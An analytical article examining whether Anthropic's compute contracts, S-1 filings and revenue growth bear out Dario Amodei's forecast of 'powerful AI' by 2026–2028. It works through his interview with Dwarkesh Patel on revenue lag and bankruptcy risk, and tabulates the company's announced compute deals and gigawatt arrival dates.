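# What Anthropic's compute contracts and revenue growth show about its AI timeline

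## The forecast, and why money might test it

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of models it sells mainly to businesses. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei have run it since 2021, with Dario as chief executive. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and it ended that day worth roughly $1.8 trillion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

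For two years Anthropic's leaders have told officials and the public that AI better than the best human experts may arrive soon, perhaps as early as late 2026 or 2027. Over much of that time the company has been signing contracts for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a 10 November filing in which the commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion. These contracts interest people who doubt the timeline as much as people who share it, because they seem to offer a way to check whether Anthropic acts on its own forecast.

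### What the forecast is

Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and writes "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

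The clause about millions of copies matters here because it makes a quantity of compute part of the definition. A brilliant model that only a few thousand people could use at once would not meet that definition. Amodei notes that the number of copies matches the size of the computer clusters he expected by about 2027.

Amodei writes in the essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but immediately adds that it could take much longer. He then sets timing aside and spends the rest of the essay on what would happen after powerful AI arrives.

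Five months later, on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) made a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also said, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the web page introducing the submission, however, Anthropic used firmer wording and a narrower window, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, which does not contain it.

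The threshold also changed slightly. Both 2025 texts describe abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas the essay says "smarter than", and neither 2025 text includes the millions of copies in its list of properties.

Different evidence would count against each claim. If nothing like powerful AI exists by the spring of 2027, the web page was wrong, but the essay was not, because "as early as" is compatible with almost any later date.

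*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), repeats the 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word. Amodei writes that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which means January 2027 to January 2028, though it could also be considerably further out. He gives two reasons. AI systems have improved smoothly for about a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks, and AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of models. He thinks there is a decent chance powerful AI arrives in one to two years and a very strong chance it arrives in the next few.

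Amodei came closest to putting numbers on his forecast in a podcast interview on 13 February 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Dwarkesh Patel asked why he expected such systems in about one year and not ten. Amodei put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks that could delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The rest reflected a doubt about the technology, because training works best where someone can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars. Later in the conversation he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". For the near term he had only a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

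Read literally, the chief executive's hunch gives about even odds of arrival by early 2028 or early 2029, and so about even odds of a later date. In the same interview he recalled his essay as having said "2026, maybe 2027", called that a hunch too, and said an error of a year or two would not surprise him. He was noticeably less confident in the interview than his company was on its website, and the interview is probably the fairer version of "Anthropic's forecast" to test against its spending.

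Amodei also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. He said it did not exist in February. In the message that accompanied the November listing, he was still writing about what "sufficiently powerful AI" could do, and the passages quoted by Business Today give no date for it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a pledge from the same message to pace training and deployment, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. The arrival date therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic chooses to postpone it.

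### The date it exists and the date it pays

The discussion so far concerns only when the capability will exist. A company that buys compute also needs to know when customers will pay for the capability at scale. The time between the two is the revenue lag.

Amodei is much less sure of the lag before revenue than of the technology. He told Patel that the trillions of dollars in revenue might start one or two years after the country of geniuses appears, and that he could stretch this to five, though he doubted it would take that long. A footnote in *The Adolescence of Technology* makes the same distinction for society at large, suggesting that powerful AI might technically be one to two years off while many of its consequences take a few years more.

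The lag has ordinary causes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to install, but a large food distributor adopts it many months after a start-up does. The distributor's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its executives have to explain to managers two levels down why the company is spending $50 million on it. Amodei thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Even so, he said he found it hard to see a world without trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In the slow case he described, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, which takes another two years to reach the trillions.

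But the buyer has to order before either date because of lead time, the wait between ordering compute and receiving it. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so an order it signs in December 2026 would bring working chips between December 2027 and June 2028. Anthropic has to size that order by guessing how much customers will be paying by then.

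A firm can correctly predict when powerful AI will arrive and still run out of money. A hypothetical firm with $25 billion in the bank predicts powerful AI for January 2028 and signs a five-year contract for $30 billion of compute a year, starting that month. The prediction is exactly right, but customers' legal and security reviews slow adoption, so revenue is $10 billion in 2028 and $15 billion in 2029 before jumping to $60 billion in 2030. Ignoring salaries and all other costs, the firm loses $20 billion in the first year and runs out of cash around the end of April 2029, eight months before its revenue would have risen to twice its compute bill.

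A patient lender could have saved the company with $10 billion. But the lender would have seen only half the revenue the company needed and a forecast for next year, and the books would have looked the same if the forecast had been wrong. Being right about the technology does not help much until it shows in the accounts. Amodei made this point to Patel using the example of an order of a trillion dollars a year, and said that being "off by a couple years" in buying data centres can be "ruinous".

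A company might fully believe its capability forecast and still order little compute because it is unsure of the lag, so a small order doesn't prove that it privately doubts the forecast.

### What an order can reveal

If Amodei's forecast is wrong, he risks some embarrassment, though he has hedged it well enough to limit even that. A bold forecast can also bring benefits. The 2025 submission that gave a date for powerful AI also asked the government for faster permits and tighter limits on chip exports, and investors pay more for a company that may be about to build such a system. Amodei is aware of this. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says one reason he has written little about AI's benefits is that companies that dwell on them can come off like propagandists. None of this makes the forecast insincere, but an insincere forecaster could have said the same things with little risk.

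A binding order is different because it can include a minimum commitment, a sum the buyer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the Substack newsletter thezvi, quotes one that requires Anthropic to spend $31 billion on Microsoft's cloud "regardless of actual usage". If its customers need only $20 billion worth, Anthropic still owes $31 billion. A company that privately expected demand to stall would be reckless to sign many contracts like that, so they are evidence of Anthropic's expectations that its essays don't provide.

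Suppliers and buyers often measure these orders in gigawatts, by the electrical power the computers draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the February interview, Amodei put the price at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's 2025 submission projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. Multiplying the two gives $50 billion to $75 billion a year for the machines behind one model, before it serves any customers, which is too much to spend just for show.

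But a company can have ordinary reasons to place a very large compute order. Anthropic reports in its filings that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, at prices Hindustan Times describes as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. A rival whose managers thought AI would level off next year at roughly its present ability, but whose product sold out every month, would order more compute too. Up to some size, its orders would be the same as those of a company that believed the forecast, so an outsider could not use them to tell the two companies apart.

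The contract dates also make it harder to infer a timeline from the spending. Observer notes that much of Anthropic's spending extends through 2045, and chips that arrive in the 2030s are as useful to someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 as to someone who expects it next spring.

Patel applied the test in the opposite direction. He argued that if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within a year or two, he ought to want the biggest data centre he could get, and that Anthropic was being strangely careful. Fortune (2026), writing the day after the interview, likewise called the company's spending plans cautious compared with those of the largest cloud companies. Critics can therefore read the same purchases as too large for a sensible business or too small for a company that believes the forecast. Only the part of an order that present customers and their likely growth cannot explain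 is evidence of belief, and that part is hard to measure from outside.

### Remarks, announcements and accounts

The three kinds of evidence are not equally reliable. Only public remarks (essays, interviews, submissions to government) include the forecast with dates, but they also cost the least to make.

The companies that strike deals also announce them, and they like large round numbers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, its cloud service, and secure additional capacity of "up to one gigawatt", as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. The $30 billion is a purchase, but "up to one gigawatt" sets a maximum with no minimum, so a reader who adds up headlines and counts both as money spent could overstate the total. At Amodei's price, a full gigawatt would add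 $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

The accounts are the strongest of the three because investors can sue over a material misstatement in them, unlike one in an optimistic essay. They come from the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026. It filed publicly on 26 October, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and amended the filing on 2 and 10 November.

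Recognised revenue is what a company books over a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue scales a recent stretch of sales up to a full year, so it measures pace. For example, the $4 billion run rate that Fortune (2026) gives for Anthropic in July 2025 is equivalent to sales of about $333 million in a month, multiplied by twelve. The two measures differ widely in a company growing this fast. Amodei told Patel that revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025, but Anthropic's recognised revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Both figures can be right, because Amodei's is the pace at the end of the year and recognised revenue adds up all twelve months, most of which had much lower sales.

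An S-1 must include audited accounts for full years, but figures for part of a year ordinarily go in without an audit. Anthropic's audited year is 2025, so the audit doesn't cover the first nine months of 2026, when the company booked $33.24 billion in revenue, about seven times as much as in 2025.

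## How Amodei reasons about buying compute early

In December 2025 Amodei told an audience in New York that Anthropic bought compute more responsibly than some of its competitors. Two months later he was predicting a country of geniuses within one to three years. Patel told him he couldn't reconcile that prediction with Anthropic's caution in buying compute, which would make sense for someone with moderate expectations.

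Patel argued that Anthropic should plan to buy trillions of dollars of compute. Employers pay something like $50 trillion a year in wages, so a system that can do everything a Nobel Prize winner does has a market worth trillions. Slow customers shouldn't hold it back much, because if JPMorgan or Moderna wouldn't hire the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. If they invented drugs and the clinical trials took a year, the owner could wait and then put the proceeds into more drugs. An AI laboratory can also always use more AI researchers, especially if its chief executive thinks AI progress feeds on itself. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. Even if they took the full three years to arrive, he argued, Anthropic ought to want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, and he saw no sign that it was building up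 to that.

### An order for a trillion dollars a year

Amodei replied that his position is consistent, because he is less sure when the revenue will arrive than when the technology will. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so at the start of 2026 he had to choose how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027 without knowing when either would arrive.

He then worked through the boldest order he could place. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to about $10 billion annualised. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A buyer who trusted the trend could reserve $1 trillion a year of compute for five years from the end of 2027, a $5 trillion commitment. But if revenue came in at "even $800 billion", Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

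He named two more ways to fail: revenue could grow fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or the expected growth could come a year late. The table shows both cases, calculated from his $10 billion base (the arithmetic is not his). In the last row, revenue stays at $10 billion through 2026 and then starts growing tenfold a year.

| Case | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Gap against $1 trillion a year of compute |
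|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| Revenue reaches $800 billion | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The base is a little low, since The Decoder (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $14 billion around the time of the interview. Fivefold annual growth from there gives $350 billion at the end of 2027, still $650 billion short of $1 trillion.

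The $800 billion case is less frightening than Amodei made it sound. Revenue would have to grow about 8.9-fold a year to get there, and if it kept growing at that rate into 2028, it would pass $1 trillion in under six weeks. The company would lose roughly $10 billion in the meantime. The 20% miss would bankrupt it only if revenue also stalled near $800 billion, leaving it $200 billion short every year for five years. Amodei does expect growth to slow at some point, so a stall is a reasonable fear.

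In the year-late case, the company falls far short even if growth resumes on schedule. If annualized revenue climbs smoothly from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, the company takes in about $390 billion that year, leaving it $610 billion short. With fivefold growth continuing through 2028, the gap is about $380 billion. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 podcast that the company had raised $75 billion since he joined two years earlier and that $50 billion more would come from Amazon and Google, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. The $610 billion gap is nearly five times the $125 billion total.

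Nobody could have sold Amodei the trillion dollars of compute in his example for 2027. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, it comes to 67 to 100 gigawatts, which is around twice what he expected the whole industry to build that year, or more. He guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and would build 30 to 40 in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Even if Patel's $10 trillion covers five years, it comes to $2 trillion a year, or about half of what Amodei expected the industry to build in 2029. Amodei himself said that Anthropic was really choosing between different amounts in the hundreds of billions.

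Amodei's second reply to Patel used the industry figures. He said that multiplying the gigawatts by the price gives "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", about what Patel thought the forecast required. That is right for 2029, when 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. For 2028 the same calculation gives only $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or up to about $2.3 trillion if the gigawatts from earlier years are added.

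Patel pointed out that this described the industry, not Anthropic. He guessed that Anthropic's compute might triple each year and reach 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at about $100 billion a year. Amodei wouldn't give a number but said that "these numbers are too small".

Amodei asked Patel whether a company gains much more from $1 trillion a year of compute than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it does if a competitor is buying a trillion. Amodei said the competitor might go bankrupt first, because being wrong about timing by a single year would destroy it. That is a decent answer about any one rival, but Anthropic has several, and if they buy that much based on different guesses about timing, one of them may guess right. Anthropic would then face a competitor with three times its compute, and Amodei did not say what he would do about that.

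### Where a laboratory's profit comes from

Patel also asked about profit, which Anthropic had told investors to expect from 2028. The geniuses might arrive around then, and Patel thought that would be a strange time to stop reinvesting. Amodei disagreed that an AI company invests for years and then turns profitable. He thinks a laboratory has to buy data centres before it knows what demand will be, so it makes a profit if it underestimates demand and a loss if it overestimates it.

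He explained this with a toy model. A laboratory pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to train new models and half for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of sales, so after paying for all its compute the laboratory has $50 billion left. (He ignored salaries and everything else.)

Amodei said a laboratory is profitable when the share of compute it spends on training is smaller than its gross margin, the part of each sales dollar left after paying for inference. If g is the gross margin and s is the inference share of compute, each dollar of inference compute brings in 1/(1 − g) dollars of sales. Sales therefore cover the whole compute bill when s/(1 − g) is greater than 1, which is the same as the training share, 1 − s, being less than g. The toy model meets this condition, with a training share of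 50% and a gross margin of 67%.

The laboratory commits to the $100 billion of compute in advance, but customer demand determines how much of it goes to inference. If customers need $70 billion of compute, sales are $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute is left for research. If they need only $30 billion, the laboratory loses $10 billion and has $70 billion of compute for research, more than it planned.

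Amodei made a slip when he said that the laboratory stops being profitable once customers need less than the planned $50 billion of compute. On his own numbers, it loses money only if they need less than $33 billion, which is when sales fall below $100 billion. The laboratory can therefore miss its sales forecast by a third and still pay for its compute. This helps his argument, since elsewhere in the interview he calls margins "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little".

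Patel asked why research should stay near half of compute if AI progress is so fast. Amodei answered that returns to research compute are logarithmic, meaning that each equal improvement needs several times more compute than the last. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies research compute by only 1.4 and yields a slightly better model. In the toy model, it also reduces sales by $60 billion. Patel replied that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". The two were partly talking about different things, because the logarithmic relationship describes how much a model improves with more training, whereas Patel had in mind running a finished model as a large staff of researchers, and nobody has measured the returns to that.

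The interview also contains an explanation of losses that does not involve forecasting errors. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made $2 billion over its life, but the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next one, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion. Such a lab loses money even if it predicts demand perfectly, and it will keep losing money until training budgets stop growing so fast. Amodei's claim that a lab with accurate forecasts is profitable every year therefore applies to a steadier industry than the one he was in. He partly acknowledged this when he described the toy model as where he projected the industry to be in a year or two.

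### The cone of uncertainty

Patel was referring to Amodei's December remarks at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Amodei spoke of a "cone of uncertainty", a phrase Anthropic also uses internally for the range of possible revenues, which widens the further ahead the company looks. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he expected Anthropic to end 2025 at an annual revenue pace of $8 billion to $10 billion and did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion.

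In his podcast interview, Rao said the range is wide because small changes in weekly growth compound into very different outcomes. Tenfold growth in a year is 4.5% a week, and fivefold growth is 3.1%. After a month, the two would be hard to tell apart in a noisy sales chart, but after two years the company growing tenfold is 100 times its original size and the other is 25 times.

Amodei's rule was to buy an amount of compute that leaves Anthropic "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning a year so poor that only one in ten would be worse. Suppose the poor case is $20 billion of revenue (he did not say which percentile that figure represented) and the margins are those of the toy model. A company that has to break even in that case can order $20 billion of compute. If revenue then reaches $50 billion, the company makes a $30 billion profit, but serving customers takes almost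 $17 billion of the compute. That leaves only about $3 billion for research, including training its next model.

Patel asked whether Anthropic expected profits because it was systematically underinvesting in compute, and Amodei said no, it was just hard to predict. That may be a fair account of his intentions, but a company that sizes its orders to survive a bad outcome knows when it signs that it will usually turn out to have ordered too little.

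In practice Anthropic limits how much of a compute shortage research absorbs, whereas in the toy model research absorbs all of it. Rao said there is a level of compute for developing models "that we will not go below", even when that makes it harder to serve customers. The company also reserves compute for its own staff, and Rao said that compute could otherwise support billions of dollars of revenue. So when demand exceeds the compute Anthropic ordered, some customers go without.

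Amodei was harder on his rivals at the summit. "There are some players who are YOLOing," he said, meaning that they were betting recklessly. He would not name them, though Sources took him to mean OpenAI. His example of overextending was a company that stacks up deals until it has to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. In February he told Patel he had the impression that some companies had not "written down the spreadsheet". He competes with these companies and gave no evidence about their planning. If $100 billion a year was too low a guess for Anthropic's own compute in 2027 or 2028, Anthropic would need well over $100 billion of revenue to pay for it, which is uncomfortably close to the sort of target he was warning about.

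When Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April for several gigawatts of chips, Rao called it a continuation of "our disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and the company's "most significant compute commitment to date". In the podcast he said that Anthropic models demand from the bottom up, looks at scenarios one to two years ahead and works backwards, and that it wants to "range towards the top end" of the outcomes. Anthropic can both survive the poor case and serve the top end only if something covers the difference, such as high margins, chips that can switch between research and customers, or investors' money. Rao said that Anthropic raises capital more because of the cone than to fund losses.

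### The plan for tenfold growth

By May 2026 Anthropic had too little compute. At its developer conference that month, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that he found this growth "too hard to handle". VentureBeat quotes him as saying the company had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year". In a longer version of the quote, in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, tenfold growth is the top of the range the company had planned for, from "it only grows a little to it grows 10x".

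The 80-fold figure is one quarter's growth, annualized. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June that revenue had more than tripled in three months, and tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth (transcript in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). On a tenfold annual path, the top of the plan, the $9 billion annual pace at the start of the year would have reached $16 billion by the end of March. Anthropic had passed $30 billion, so demand was about twice the top of the plan, not the eight times that comparing 80 with 10 suggests. That is still a large gap because the company ordered most of its capacity a year or more earlier.

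Amodei told Chang that it "would not have been rational to plan for 80x", because a company that does so and gets 10x has an eighth of the revenue it expected. He is surely right, but Patel had asked why Anthropic was not buying for the growth Amodei thought possible, not why it hadn't planned for 80x. In February, Amodei had said that Anthropic's purchases "won't capture the full 10x a year". Planning for a range that includes tenfold growth is a weaker commitment than buying enough compute to serve it.

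The June interview makes this even less clear. Amodei said Anthropic was "planning for a 10x a year growth in compute", but a minute earlier he had said it would have three or four times as much compute in a year. He probably meant that demand would grow tenfold. If so, each unit of compute has to earn roughly three times as much as before, through more efficient models, higher prices or a smaller share of compute for research. Rao said that new models are sometimes several times cheaper to run than the previous generation, so this may be possible.

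Amodei also told Chang that the market for compute is "liquid", and that a company with enough demand can get what it needs in "a month or two". This is hard to reconcile with February's account of reserving data centres one or two years ahead. If it's true, Anthropic can partly make up for ordering too little but can't undo ordering too much, so caution makes sense almost regardless of what the company believes about powerful AI. But buying late only works if somebody else has spare chips, which Anthropic found in May in a data centre belonging to Elon Musk. Rao expects such near-term capacity to cover a shrinking share of the company's needs as those needs grow.

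### Would geniuses have to wait for customers?

Much of Amodei's answer depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Patel calls diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse people make when a model can't do a job. He compared adopting an AI with hiring a person. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what each of them learns. Employers risk choosing a bad candidate when they hire a human, but once they have vetted one AI, they can hire identical copies of it. Companies hire humans despite these difficulties because humans are useful, so he argued that companies should adopt an equally useful AI faster than they hire people.

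Amodei answered that even AI geniuses would face the kind of delays that slow Claude Code's adoption in large firms, so AI would spread fast but not "infinitely fast". He said that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that after 50 years of polio vaccine, people are still trying to eradicate the disease in remote places. He expects most of the economy to move faster than that.

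The medical examples weaken Patel's suggestion that the geniuses could just start companies, because such a company would still need trials, factories, licences and buyers. Patel's own scenario allowed a year for the trials. The examples are much less relevant to software, design or financial analysis, where the work happens on a computer and the main delay is a manager's decision.

Amodei's own growth figures put a limit on the lag. He told Patel that powerful AI might be compelling enough for revenue already in the hundreds of billions to grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold. Starting from $200 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half at threefold growth and in one year at fivefold growth, which agrees with his estimate of one to two years. A five-year lag from the same starting point would mean growth of 38% a year, so a country of geniuses would be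 spreading far more slowly than Claude did in 2025. A lag that long would make more sense for a weaker system that needs a lot of human supervision.

Even with a short lag between capability and revenue, AI would earn oddly little at first. In Amodei's slow scenario, revenue is still only in the low hundreds of billions of dollars when millions of copies of a better-than-Nobel scientist arrive, each working at many times human speed. That is less than 1% of Patel's $50 trillion figure for wages. This could happen if customers are slow to reorganise their work around the copies, but a listener who doubts that AI will be so capable so soon could explain the low revenue more simply, as a sign that the AI will be less capable than Amodei expects.

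Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is enough to justify Anthropic's caution, even without the lag. To explain why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, Amodei asked what would happen if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead, and answered, "You go bankrupt." The bankruptcy in that example comes entirely from the technology arriving a year late. His own even odds on one to three years allow for a delay of that size, and a year's delay does the most damage in the table. Even someone who expected customers to buy powerful AI as soon as it existed would have to refuse the trillion-dollar order if they could not say within a year when that would be.

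## The deals in order, and when the capacity arrives

Anthropic signed several compute deals between October 2025 and October 2026. Together they cost far less than the trillion dollars a year that Amodei had refused to order. Anthropic announced most of them itself, usually with the supplier, so outsiders can see roughly what it bought, when the chips should arrive and why it said it wanted them.

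Anthropic left some dates out of its announcements, and its S-1 includes no gigawatt figures or breakdown by chip, as Tom's Hardware notes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the terms the S-1 gives for Amazon and SpaceX. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists Nscale and Lambda among the suppliers that Anthropic names. The Broadcom figures come from InterCapital, an investment firm. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from these sources.

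| Announced | Supplier | Chip | Size | Start | End | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Google | TPU | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | 2026 | — | Customer demand, also safety testing and research |
| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack | — | $50 billion of US data centres | During 2026 | — | Customer demand, and research at the frontier |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | $30 billion of cloud capacity, plus up to 1 GW | — | — | Wider access to Claude |
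| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPU | 5 GW, about 3.5 GW of it from Broadcom | 2027 | 2031 for Broadcom's part | Customer demand |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW, nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | April 2036 | Customer demand, and strain on the service |
| May 2026, enlarged up to October | SpaceX | Nvidia | Over 220,000 chips and 0.3 GW at first; later size — | May 2026, all by December | 2029 | Higher usage limits for customers |
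| By October 2026 | Nscale, Lambda and AMD | AMD's own; others — | — | — | — | Demand exceeds available compute (general statement in the S-1) |

### What each supplier provides

Anthropic rents cloud computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which own the buildings and machines. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. The Microsoft deal uses Nvidia's GPUs, which most AI companies train on.

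Under the April deal with Google, Anthropic would get some of the capacity as a Google Cloud service and some as TPUs supplied through Broadcom (Google Cloud, 2026). Anthropic first described the total as "multiple gigawatts" and in May listed it as 5 GW. If about 3.5 GW comes through Broadcom, the other 1.5 GW presumably comes through Google Cloud, though that split is a guess.

Anthropic could have the chips in Colossus 1 within weeks, when it usually waits a year or more, because SpaceX had a finished data centre to spare. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, wrote that he was fine with leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because his own AI unit "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

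Fluidstack and Lambda are "neoclouds", young companies that rent out computing power. Anthropic also works with TeraWulf and Hut 8, which used to mine cryptocurrency and now build data centres. Miners needed a lot of cheap electricity, so they already have land and power, which have become hard to get. Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of customers, and the smaller companies can often bring capacity online sooner, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

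Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) reported that the Fluidstack project was the first major build-out Anthropic took on directly rather than through a cloud partner. By autumn 2026 the company had made this a general strategy, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. Anthropic expects Direct to provide a growing share of its compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The Broadcom equipment it will lease from a newly created finance company is due to start arriving in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

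Anthropic says it uses several kinds of chip mainly so that it can match each job to the chip that does it best, and so that a problem with one supplier doesn't stop everything. Price matters too. When Anthropic announced the October 2025 deal, Google Cloud's chief executive attributed it to the "price-performance" that Anthropic's teams had seen with TPUs.

Anthropic gives another reason in its S-1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the company, buy its models and compete with it, and they could decide to "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted by Forlini). Anthropic has therefore spent years on software that assigns work to different chips across different clouds. Without that software, Colossus 1, which came with Nvidia chips, would have been much less useful to Anthropic, whose main supplier at the time was Amazon.

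### What is running, what is due and what is only a ceiling

Some of the capacity was running before the largest deals. In its April announcement with Amazon, Anthropic said it was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon put nearly half a million in Project Rainier, a cluster the two companies launched together. Colossus 1 was to follow within weeks of the May announcement, with over 220,000 chips drawing more than 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. Anthropic doubled the main usage limits on Claude Code for paying subscribers the same day, which suggests it was confident the chips were coming.

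Other capacity has an expected arrival date. Google's first gigawatt was due during 2026, and nearly 1 GW from Amazon was due by the end of that year. Anthropic expected all the SpaceX capacity in December 2026. The Google and Broadcom capacity begins to arrive in 2027, but the announcement gives only that start date.

The remaining numbers are maximums, and the largest is Amazon's "up to 5 GW". Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. Amodei says a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so that would pay for 0.7 to 1.1 GW throughout the term. The minimum spending would therefore cover roughly the capacity due by the end of 2026. This is an estimate, and Amazon says its chips are cheaper than others. Anthropic can add the other four gigawatts, for another $40 billion to $60 billion a year, if it wants them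 and can pay.

Microsoft's "up to one gigawatt" is also a maximum, as is Google's "up to one million" chips. In its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic only "expressed interest" in several gigawatts of data centres in orbit, which is weaker than agreeing to a maximum.

### How much arrives by early 2027

The next table adds up the announced gigawatts. It counts "well over" and "nearly" one gigawatt as one, and counts every ceiling in full. It leaves out Fluidstack, Nscale, Lambda, AMD and SpaceX's later expansion because they have no published gigawatt figures.

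| Deal | Announced, GW | Due by the end of 2026, GW | Later or undated, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| SpaceX, May 2026 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 12.3 | 2.3 | 10 |

Only about a fifth of the announced gigawatts were due by the end of 2026. In 2025 Anthropic said on its website that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and most of the compute it has announced since then is due after that.

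Anthropic's total capacity is larger than 2.3 GW because it includes older chips and deals whose sizes haven't been published. Two people familiar with its plans told The Indian Express that Anthropic would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. The sources are unnamed and were describing a plan, but theirs is the only overall figure. If the capacity planned for 2027 is added evenly through the year, Anthropic would have about 4.4 GW at the end of March 2027.

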